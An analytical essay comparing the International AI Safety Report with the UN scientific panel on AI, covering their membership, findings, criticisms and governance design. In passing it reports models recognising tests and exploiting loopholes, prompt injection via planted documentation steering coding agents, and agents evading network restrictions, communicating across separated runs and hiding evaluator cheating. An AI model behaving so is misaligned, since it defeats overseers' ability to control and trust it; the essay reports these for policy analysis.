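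The report finds that attackers have a harder time than before getting harmful answers out of a model, but can still succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Bengio and colleagues therefore favour several layers of protection, so that one may catch what another misses. Layers around a model offer less protection when the developer has released its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

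The conclusion with the most direct consequences for regulators is that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap". One reason for it is that tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. Another is that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. Testing still has some value, but a law that treats a passed test as proof of safety would be poorly founded.

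The 2026 edition expresses its confidence in ordinary words, and that confidence varies by subject. It calls the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It remains unclear whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. The main finding on biological weapons is that several developers could not rule out that their models would help a novice. Evidence on risks from future systems comes largely from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will stall, continue or accelerate sharply, a range wide enough to support very different policies.

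One of the February report's more reassuring statements, that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, was called into question within months. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) used a broader definition, under which humans have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, even if only temporarily. People did halt the agents that breached Hugging Face, so the incident does not strictly refute the February statement. But the UN Panel found that halting them was no guarantee that humans can reliably control agents even today. Bengio had a leading role in both documents, which disagree less than they seem to because they define loss of control differently.

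### Which governments backed it

The United States did not back the 2026 edition. The panel list of July 2025 still included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but the United States is missing from the list in the published edition. It is the only country that was dropped. The 29 remaining countries include China, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia.

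Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not explain why. The United States may have objected to the content, or the decision may have been part of a broader retreat from international agreements, as the country had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

Backing the Report commits a government to very little. According to the disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A listed country has nominated an expert and allowed its name to appear, which is a much smaller commitment than approving a summary line by line. The American refusal therefore had little effect on the Report's substance. Many of its writers still came from American universities, and the main American developers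 still reviewed it. But the Report lost political standing in the country where most frontier models are developed.

### Has it influenced decisions?

The evidence that people use the Report is much stronger than the evidence that it has changed decisions. A citation shows that someone has read the Report or wants to invoke its authority. Evidence of a changed decision would be a government or company that acted differently because of something in the Report.

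Several governments have helped publicise the Report. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. The Australian government's page *International AI safety report 2026* summarises the findings and names the Australians who contributed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the second edition alongside the UN Panel's preliminary report. These examples do not show that the Report changed any policy.

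Researchers have put the Safety Report to more practical use in setting a research agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which researchers, developers and officials helped to revise, draws its proposals from the Report and from other recent attempts to rank research needs. But Bengio sat on the steering committee, so this is not quite independent use of the Report, and the Consensus's priorities still need funding.

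The UN Panel also described the evidence dilemma, the Report's central idea, in almost the same terms when it released its preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel, so he may have brought the idea to it.

Its record at the summits is less encouraging. The first full edition was meant to inform the Paris summit of February 2025 but came out less than two weeks beforehand. In *A summary of what’s in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, a set of lecture slides from Victoria University of Wellington, Knott writes of this aim, "that didn't happen!" This is one academic's brief verdict, but the timing makes it believable, because officials usually settle most of a summit's text well in advance. The second edition came out similarly close to the India summit. The organisers said that its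 findings would inform the discussions there, but this doesn't show that they did.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* counts the Report among the summits' early achievements, together with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies made voluntary promises about managing risk. This recognition is fair because such a document is hard to produce at all, but it isn't evidence of what the Report went on to achieve. The companies' 2025 safety frameworks can't be credited to the Report either, because the companies may have been acting on the Commitments or responding to commercial and legal pressures.

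Part of the difficulty is that governments at an AI summit, unlike the parties to the ozone treaty, have no duty to respond to the assessment. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an update to the Oxford paper, argue that the summits' informal structures, host-driven agendas and ad hoc secretariat limit their long-term effect on policy. The group includes Bengio and two members of the Safety Report's secretariat, so some of the people who produce the assessment evidently see a problem with the summits that receive it.

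### Criticisms and replies

The most detailed criticism is in the Carnegie paper, which assessed the 2024 interim version. The paper praised the work as the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks, and attributed most of the report's faults to how quickly it was written.

Critics complained that the Report's scope was too narrow because it covered only advanced general-purpose AI and omitted systems such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect many people. Bengio and colleagues have since narrowed the scope further, arguing that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest and that the UN Panel can address the rest. This argument is stronger now than it would have been in 2024, when the UN Panel did not exist.

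The paper also noted, like Seoighe, that the Report focused on risks although many countries care at least as much about benefits. The 2026 edition acknowledges benefits in healthcare, science and education, and responds that fully realising them depends on managing the risks. That may well be true, but a health minister deciding whether a given use of AI is worth its dangers also needs an assessment of its benefits.

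The Report has also been criticised because it uses published sources and has no means of taking in proprietary or classified data. Readers can look up what the writers relied on, which they could not do with a confidential test result, but the Report may lag behind what developers already know. Bengio and colleagues themselves list developers' incentives to withhold information among the main obstacles to managing risk, but a team of volunteers and academics has no power to overcome those incentives.

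The least well answered criticism of the report is that too few countries take part and most of them are rich. The advisory panel's membership derives from the guest list the United Kingdom drew up for the Bletchley summit in 2023. The 2024 rules called for a review of membership after each summit, but the 2026 panel had the same countries as the year before, minus the United States. Only three of the panel's 29 countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are in sub-Saharan Africa. The 2026 edition had some African reviewers, including the African Centre for Technology Studies, and it warns that risks may take different forms where adoption and infrastructure differ. But commenting on a draft gives countries little say over which risks the writers study.

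## How does the UN scientific panel work, and what did its first report deliver?

The UN Panel has a wider membership and covers more subjects than the Safety Report's advisory panel. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, including seven in sub-Saharan Africa. They are responsible for their report's text, while the advisory panel comments on a draft written by others. They cover the economy, education, human rights and children's safety as well as the risks of frontier models. But they had only three months for their first report, and the governments that created the Panel left much of its procedure undefined.

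### Choosing the members

The UN General Assembly set the selection process in resolution 79/325. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. Governments may nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must consider them but need not recommend them. The criteria are expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary outlook, and a balance of regions and of men and women. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

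The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. According to the UN, they are 19 women and 21 men, and they held their first meeting on 3 March. The members must elect two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

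The nationality limit holds the United States to two members, despite its lead in frontier AI. China and Germany also have two, and no other country has more than one. The limit restricts American companies less. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, Oweke counted four members who work for large US technology companies, so at least two of them must sit as nationals of other countries. The affiliation limit caps each company at two members, but the resolution sets no limit for the industry as a whole.

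Four members out of 40 cannot dictate a text that needs broad agreement, but they may have a lot of influence on subjects that few of their colleagues know first-hand, including how developers test their models. The Safety Report avoided this problem by using developers only as reviewers. The UN's choice brings more industry knowledge into the drafting, so it matters more that readers can find out about members' interests.

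### Independence and disclosure

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so after their appointment. Members serve in a personal capacity and have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", under which they promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The UN staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content.

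The resolution does not require anyone to publish the members' disclosures. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the Panel's report contained no individual declarations of interest. The Panel's report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture by donors or companies. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, which makes it hard to dismiss their criticism as hostility to the project.

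The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations of interests in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them, so confidentiality alone would not make the UN Panel unusual. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee, with rules on when members must stand aside.

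The subject came up again in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but published declarations would have let readers judge their importance without waiting for a journalist to discover them.

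Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments filter the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as they can when they approve an IPCC summary. In September the Panel answered that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

### Missing rules of procedure

The resolution allows the Panel to set up working groups and to consult outside experts informally, but it does not specify how members should reach a conclusion or who should write the rules for doing so. Oweke attributes this vagueness to political expediency, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. In the IPCC and IPBES, by contrast, a plenary of all member governments decides the rules for conflicts of interest and for preparing and approving reports.

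The gap did let members start work without waiting for governments to negotiate a rulebook. However much control governments should have, the panel needs a way to decide when it has reached agreement and how to handle a member's objections. The Safety Report's 2024 rules covered both, and the UN Panel could publish similar rules without anyone's permission.

### The limits of the mandate

The Assembly asked the Panel for one summary report a year, and thematic briefs when the Panel considers them necessary. It asked the Panel to synthesise existing research, not to test models. The resolution provides no laboratory and no right to demand information from developers, so the capability figures in the first report all come from other people's work. Many of the benchmark scores came from the research organisation Epoch AI. The report's account of AI's cybersecurity capabilities drew largely on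 Anthropic, which had built the model described, and on Mozilla, which had used it to find flaws in its Firefox browser.

Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel contradicts itself by warning that developers largely design their own safety tests while relying on evidence from developers without explaining how it corrects for their interests. Because the Panel can only synthesise existing evidence, it has little choice about using such material. However, it could mark which findings rest only on a company's own claims with almost no extra effort.

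The reports must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may describe what a policy has achieved elsewhere, but it may not tell governments to adopt it. The preliminary report comes close to prescribing policy in places. The members write that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. They call a UN-based platform a "promising option" for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists, and suggest that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. These endorsements are mild, but a critic could point out that two of them favour the UN, which hosts the Panel.

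Individual members can advocate policies that the Panel has not recommended. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bengio, the Panel's Co-Chair, called for the licensing of frontier AI on 23 September, two days after the Panel published a brief without recommendations. The resolution does not forbid members to hold or express political views, but few delegates are likely to separate the Co-Chair's opinions from the Panel's findings when they hear both in the same week.

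The Assembly excluded all military AI from the scope of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel took this to rule out autonomous weapons, as well as chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. It still covers misuse by private actors. This boundary is hard to maintain in cybersecurity, because a model that finds a flaw in an operating system is equally useful to a criminal, a software company and an army.

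Governments can comment on the Panel's work but do not vote on it. The Co-Chairs may update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear delegates' views. They gave one such briefing on 19 June 2026 (UN, 2026), twelve days before the first report came out.

### A report in three months

The members wrote the preliminary report in the three months after their first meeting. They met once in person, for three days, and held more than 60 virtual meetings, or nearly five a week. They mention no outside review in their account of the process, and describe the report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts later. The IPCC's minimum comment periods total 22 weeks, which is longer than the panel's entire project.

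The haste shows in some small errors. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives the starting year as 1940 and limits the figure to the United States. Elsewhere, the Panel describes a rise in Mozilla's monthly security fixes from between 20 and 30 to 423 as a 1,000% surge, when the increase was at least 1,300%. Neither error affects a main conclusion, but outside reviewers tend to catch such mistakes, and many ministers will read only the summary.

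The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". Tucker and colleagues complain that this wording obscures disagreement, although the Panel's task includes documenting it. This is only partly fair, because the Panel does report conflicting research, such as economic forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. But it does not show where its own members disagree or which findings they hold with more confidence, so readers cannot tell whether all 40 members or a bare majority supported a given sentence.

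### Findings on capabilities and safeguards

The Panel found that AI capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Its evidence includes three difficult tests:

| Test | Earlier best score | Best score in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions across many subjects | 8% | 45%, after 16 months |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions at doctoral level | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
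| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 19% in January 2025 | 88% |

Leading models have improved further since then, so the scores show the pace of progress better than they describe current systems. The Panel also cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. On a set of AI research tasks, agents did better than human researchers when the work took up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The Panel considers such results a minimum estimate of what AI can do, because models had improved since the tests.

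The report's most detailed example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers within weeks. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Developers restricted access to such models, and the Panel takes this as a sign of how much now depends on decisions inside a few firms. Each company sets its own thresholds for holding back a model, and no outsider verifies them.

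The Panel concluded that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. There is no scientific guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, and there are documented cases of agents not doing so. Attackers who planted instructions in documentation or code that popular coding agents consulted got the agents to carry out harmful commands in up to 84% of attempts. Developers of closed models have the most power to prevent misuse, but the Panel judges even their measures insufficient.

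Two of the findings would change how regulators work. First, the Panel holds that evaluators must examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings, because a model that is safe in a chat window may not be safe with access to a company's network. Second, it finds that human oversight, which many laws and policies treat as a remedy, does not automatically improve the outcome, even when a person is involved at every step. People are most useful where a task is highly uncertain, depends on context or ethical judgement, or produces results that nobody can yet check automatically.

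### Questions without a confident answer

The Panel listed seven subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions:

| Subject | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Productivity | Whether gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies |
| Jobs | The overall effect on employment, and whether new work will be widespread and of good quality |
| Chemical and biological misuse by private actors | How large the risk is, and what conditions could lead to a deliberate pandemic |
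| Environment | The full use of energy, water and minerals, which nobody measures in a standard way |
| Supply chain | The combined effects of mining, chip production, data work, training and disposal |
| Governance | Whether laws, standards and company policies work in practice |
| People and societies | How individual use of AI adds up to effects on trust, autonomy and civic life |

The entry on jobs shows why the Panel was cautious. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A government relying on either country's data alone would get the wrong idea of what to expect at home. The Panel also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, but found little evidence of whether they work. This gap is more awkward because it leaves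 the Panel with little to offer legislators who want to know which one to copy.

Governments could close some of these gaps themselves. The Panel notes that national statistical offices need updated methods, as well as data from developers, to measure AI's effects on wages and productivity. Closing other gaps depends on companies disclosing more.

The Panel presents the list only as a set of examples, but it leaves out loss of control. In its September brief, the Panel acknowledged that there is no reliable estimate of the likelihood of outcomes such as human marginalisation or extinction. The July list should have included that uncertainty too, because it bears on more far-reaching decisions than most of the seven items do.

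### What the report added

A UN (2026) press release called the report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The second Safety Report had assessed the risks five months earlier, so the claim to be first depends on the Panel's coverage of opportunities and its standing with the whole UN membership. The Panel relies on the Safety Report for several of its central points, including the warning that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Officials who had read the Safety Report in February would have learned about the spring's advances in cybersecurity from the Panel's report, but little else new about frontier risks.

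The Panel added more on subjects that Bengio and colleagues had left to others, including when AI helps in health care and education. It reports that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and that this prevented blindness where a network of clinics could treat the patients identified. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48%, and a tutoring version that gave guided hints improved them by 127%. When researchers later assessed the students, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse, which suggests that they had learned less than their practice scores implied.

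The report's material on languages is most clearly relevant to countries usually left out of discussions about AI. Current models offer little benefit in most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence about a patient's treatment. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. A government that relied on a developer's safety tests in English could therefore overestimate how safely the same model would behave in local languages.

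None of this research was new, and the Panel gives each of its seven domains only a few pages. The report is useful because it collects the research in one place and comes from a body that governments in every region helped to appoint. That makes it quite useful to a small foreign ministry with no AI staff, but much less so to the United Kingdom or Japan.

### How readers received it

Participants at the first Global Dialogue, the intended audience for the Panel's findings, discussed them in four thematic groups a few days after publication, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, highlighted the speed of development, the concentration of power and the persuasiveness of AI-enabled falsehoods. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* welcomed the report as a contrast to the previous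 month's G7 summit, where heads of state had met technology executives while the rest of the world looked on. This praise was mainly for the process and would have applied to almost any competent report from the same 40 people.

In Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio objected to the Panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". The definition does not mention the people who build these systems, and Salvaggio argues that equating data with "experience" makes machines sound human. He compares it with the definitions that the OECD has used since 2019. The first of those referred to "human-defined objectives", but the OECD dropped the phrase in 2023. The Panel also assigns responsibility clearly enough elsewhere in the report. It states that private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards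 and release, and that AI's power to persuade is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio's criticism is sound for the definition, which matters because lawmakers may copy it, but it does not fit the report as a whole.

Tucker and colleagues thought that the Panel paid too much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk compared with the harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. However, only one of the seven domain chapters deals mainly with security, while others cover rights, the economy, culture and children. The critics also accused the Panel of dwelling on the weaknesses of governance instead of building on existing law such as the EU's AI Act, but the Panel writes that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. Their criticism of the Panel's method is stronger.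 The Panel never explained how it chose or ranked its topics, so it cannot easily refute the suspicion that members simply wrote about what they knew.

In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (Tech Policy Press), McNeil accepted the finding that countries can gain access to AI while losing control over it, but doubted that a global fund would solve the problem. A country may build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. A fund could pay for more of this infrastructure without making any country less dependent. The Panel wrote only that such a fund "may help", so the disagreement is smaller than it looks, but the Panel's report does not examine whether the fund would reduce dependence.

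### The first thematic brief

In July the Panel announced plans for briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The breach of Hugging Face took priority, and the Panel's first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covered it in September. Without a human directing the individual steps, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator.

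The Panel relied on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It did not investigate the breach itself. Its contribution was to consider the incident alongside other evidence and draw lessons for governments. One lesson is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern, which supports sharing reports across borders. The Panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

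The panel released its first report as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates at the same address and keep earlier versions available. This is a sensible way to publish quickly, but readers can't tell from the label how much outside review the findings have had.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the Panel had treated a company's failure as a defect in its model. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because a fixed goal, few legitimate ways to reach it and weak rules made harmful shortcuts the logical route. The remedy would then be to hold the company liable, which requires no theory of loss of control. The Panel had also addressed corporate responsibility. Its press release gave neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and the brief discusses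 civil liability, along with the difficulty of proving causation and of covering losses too large for one firm.

The critics are more persuasive about the Panel's language. The Panel states that words such as "goal" and "try" are shorthand and do not imply humanlike minds, but later writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group. A diplomat could easily read that as a claim about motives. Still, governments have reason to worry about agents that evade controls, whether or not those agents want anything.

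The brief also reached readers outside the AI field. *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), by Lebanon's National Human Rights Commission, discussed it as a human rights issue within two weeks. Such an institution could hardly have analysed the incident from technical reports, though an article does not amount to a change in policy.

### The decision in 2027

The General Assembly could end or change the Panel's mandate before its members' terms end in early 2029. Under resolution 79/325, the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference during the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly takes no decision.

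The next annual report, which the UN describes as the first comprehensive one, is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. A few months later, governments can vote on whether the Panel survives. They will have only that report, the preliminary report and any briefs published by then to judge it by. The members will have had about ten months to write the new report, more than three times as long as for the first, which leaves time for outside review and for publishing a method. They will also be assessing the policies of the governments that can vote on the Panel's survival.

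## Should governments have to approve what the scientists write?

Governments can end the UN Panel's mandate in 2027, but they have no vote on the content of its reports. Many of the developing countries that helped create the Panel had asked for something closer to the IPCC, where governments approve the summary line by line. Richer countries opposed any way for governments to influence the experts.

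### Ownership against delay and dilution

Supporters of government approval argue that officials are more likely to act on findings they have already discussed and accepted. In their 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues also value the process of reaching agreement itself, because the people involved work in other international forums and on policy at home. Approval also makes it more awkward for a government to reject a finding later. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that negotiators in the UN climate talks should not reopen an IPCC summary once governments have endorsed it, although the quarrel over the 2018 report on 1.5°C shows that they sometimes do.

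Approval would also give a say to countries that use AI without building it. In a June 2026 briefing to the General Assembly, Ressa traced the dispute over the Panel's independence to the Global South's experience of depending on systems it did not build, cannot inspect and does not control (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The Group of 77 (2025), a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiate jointly at the UN, wanted a balance between "political legitimacy and scientific credibility". This argument has some force, because an AI panel makes choices that science cannot settle. It must decide how many pages to give to loss of control and how many to poor countries' lack of computing power. Those decisions depend on priorities, and 40 experts have no special authority to set priorities for everyone.

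Opponents expect government approval to delay reports and weaken their content. The last round of government comments and the approval session hardly slow the IPCC, but they would take up about a sixth of an annual cycle. They would also have roughly doubled the two months or so that the UN Panel needed for its brief on the Hugging Face breach.

Dilution is the more serious worry. The Carnegie paper singles out areas of great uncertainty, such as the likelihood of future scenarios, and mentions complaints that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. The gravest risks from frontier AI also have the weakest evidence, so a delegate who wants to delete an awkward sentence can truthfully object that nobody has proved it. Many governments also have a stake in the conclusions. China and France, for example, want to build up their own AI industries.

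Keeping governments out does not remove the pressure to compromise. Ressa told the Assembly that 40 scientists who have to agree will move towards middle positions, and described the first report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Bommasani reports a similar criticism of the IPCC, that its search for consensus favours outcomes with firm numerical estimates and can play down extreme ones. The Safety Report's chair can avoid this problem by deciding disputed points alone, but readers then depend heavily on one person's judgement.

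### A slow report and a fast one

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues concluded that no single process could satisfy both sides, so they proposed separate UN and independent reports. Scientists and governments would write the UN report together over several years, covering benefits as well as risks. Different working groups would handle different subjects so that countries at every level of AI development would find something useful in it. Governments might endorse the list of questions for the independent annual report on advanced AI, but they would take no part in drafting it, which would leave the scientists freer to describe uncertain future scenarios.

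The fast report would need a permanent host, and the Carnegie paper found fault with all three main candidates. The network of AI institutes was close to the technology but had few member countries, and China was not one of them. The OECD had long experience of producing yearly technical reports, but most of its 38 members were rich countries. The International Science Council, which coordinates scientific bodies worldwide, was more inclusive but often received its funding project by project. The 2026 Safety Report still had no permanent host when it appeared.

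Under this plan, the two bodies could share advisers and observers, and the UN could formally request the annual report as a source for its own. Pouget and colleagues advise against closer ties, because a dispute at the UN could then hold up the scientists. They also advise the UN against relying on the independent report alone, because some states might feel excluded and reject the result. The two reports might also contradict each other, and each government could then cite whichever suits it.

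Governments have ended up with two fast reports, the Safety Report and the UN Panel's, and no slow one that they help to write. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN, fearing that it would dilute the material on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that governments' participation brings. The fear of dilution looks exaggerated so far, since the Panel devoted its first brief to loss of control. It is too early to tell whether the Panel lacks legitimacy.

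### A council of 40 states

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) tried to combine speed and government approval in one body. Trager had also worked on the Carnegie paper. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states for three-year terms. Each region would have three or four guaranteed seats, with the rest open to any state, and the leading AI countries would normally have a place. The council was modelled on two UN bodies, the 36-state council for civil aviation and the 35-state board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

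Below the council, 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write an annual report. They would draw on four working groups, each with 15 to 20 other specialists, up to three of whom could have industry ties. The experts would have to agree among themselves, but they would do so by including every credible position, which should reduce the pull towards the centre that Ressa described. The council would approve the choice of experts and the annual report.

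The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the 40-member council, or 27 states, voted to change it. Any 14 states could therefore protect the text, but they could also block the whole report, because approving it would take 27 votes too. A state that lost a dispute over a sentence could record its dissent in a footnote. Under strict consensus, any single state could hold up a sentence or the whole report.

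| Action | Two-thirds rule | Strict consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a sentence the experts wrote | 27 states vote for removal | 1 state refuses to accept it |
| Keep a disputed sentence | 14 states vote against removal | All 40 states accept it |
| Approve the report | 27 states | All 40 states |
| Stop the report | 14 states | 1 state |

The rule would work well against a lone objector but less well against a bloc. Suppose 14 states dislike a paragraph on military suppliers or data centres. They cannot delete it alone, but they can threaten to vote down the entire report. If 13 of the other 26 states then give way to save the report, the bloc has the 27 votes it needs to delete the paragraph. Morse and colleagues weaken this threat by having the working groups publish their own reports every six months without the council's approval, so governments could block the annual report but could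 not keep its evidence secret.

Abstentions could further lower the number of votes needed. The General Assembly, one of the models for the two-thirds rule, counts only votes for and against. If the council did the same and ten states abstained, 20 votes would be enough to rewrite a passage and 11 to stop the report.

The distribution of seats matters as much as the threshold. The Group of 77 includes 134 of the UN's 193 members. In a council with the same proportions, it would hold about 28 of the 40 seats and could rewrite the report without any other country's support, though such a varied bloc would seldom vote together. If the UN's five regional groups had eight seats each, any two groups could stop a report, but three groups together would be three votes short of rewriting it.

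In one respect, the council would have more power than governments have in the IPCC, because 27 states could overrule the expert committee, whereas IPCC authors can refuse a change that misrepresents the science. The council would need a similar safeguard, or at least a rule letting the experts publish their original wording beside the amended version.

### Leaving consensus to researchers

Bommasani would give the lead to NeurIPS, an annual AI research conference that drew over 16,000 people in 2024. He distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. Researchers already produce plenty of evidence. Bommasani regards the Safety Report as the best synthesis available, but doubts that its writers could also take on the work of bringing a divided field to agreement. Writing before the UN Panel existed, he knew of no established process for doing so.

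The proposal is to run cheap trials. A standing group of researchers could work on disputed questions through the year and present its conclusions at the NeurIPS conference. NeurIPS could also invite papers that survey expert opinion or explain why studies conflict, and hold debates with surveys before and after the conference.

Bommasani suggests starting with two questions. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them by methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed which tests qualify. They also disagree about training-compute thresholds, which some defend, others consider a poor guide to risk, and others would use only with additional measures. Regulators need answers to both questions, and technical expertise matters more in answering them than diplomatic balance.

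Bommasani's reply to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much is that climate scientists once did too, and that people with opposing views of the future can still agree on how to measure things. The industry's influence is a harder problem. Companies help to fund NeurIPS, and many of their employees attend. Bommasani believes the conference could manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But it would be much harder to replace the large part of the field that works for companies a threshold would regulate than to replace a reviewer who has a conflict.

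Governments would have no formal role, so the process could make findings more credible but would give no ministry a reason to feel responsible for them. It would therefore work better as a source for the official panels than as a substitute.

### How the UN settled it

Negotiations on the UN Panel began in January 2025. In February the Group of 77 asked for a model "akin to the IPCC", with a plenary of governments, an elected bureau and independent scientists in working groups. It also wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies, particularly on questions that matter to developing countries. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, who co-facilitated the talks, listed different ideas in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), including independent experts drawn from open nominations under a selection committee. The Group of 77 "strongly"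 rejected the committee in March. Neither of its statements explicitly demanded a right to approve reports, but a plenary modelled on the IPCC's would have been the natural place for one.

The co-facilitators issued the first full text, the zero draft, on 19 March. It divided the Panel into 20 experts in charge of the reports and 40 advisers who would contribute to them. In its comments on the draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed the small expert committee as quick enough to keep up with the technology. It also wanted private-sector members on the Panel and a clear statement that the Panel would not do new research. Governments went through the draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

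| Text (2025) | Who chooses the members | Governments' role in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the General Assembly elects 40 advisers | None directly; the advisers serve in a personal capacity |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A committee of 20, of whom governments elect ten and the Secretary-General appoints ten | A plenary of states discusses the work twice a year and gives input |
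| Revision 2, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, with "due consideration" for nominations by states and others; the Assembly appoints them | One session a year to give views |
| Revision 3, 24 June | As in revision 2, with at most two members per nationality | Up to two sessions a year |
| Revision 4, 17 July | No mention of states' nominations; at most two members per affiliation, with no limit by nationality | Up to two sessions a year |
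| Final text, 26 August | States' nominations regain "due consideration"; both limits apply | Up to two sessions a year |

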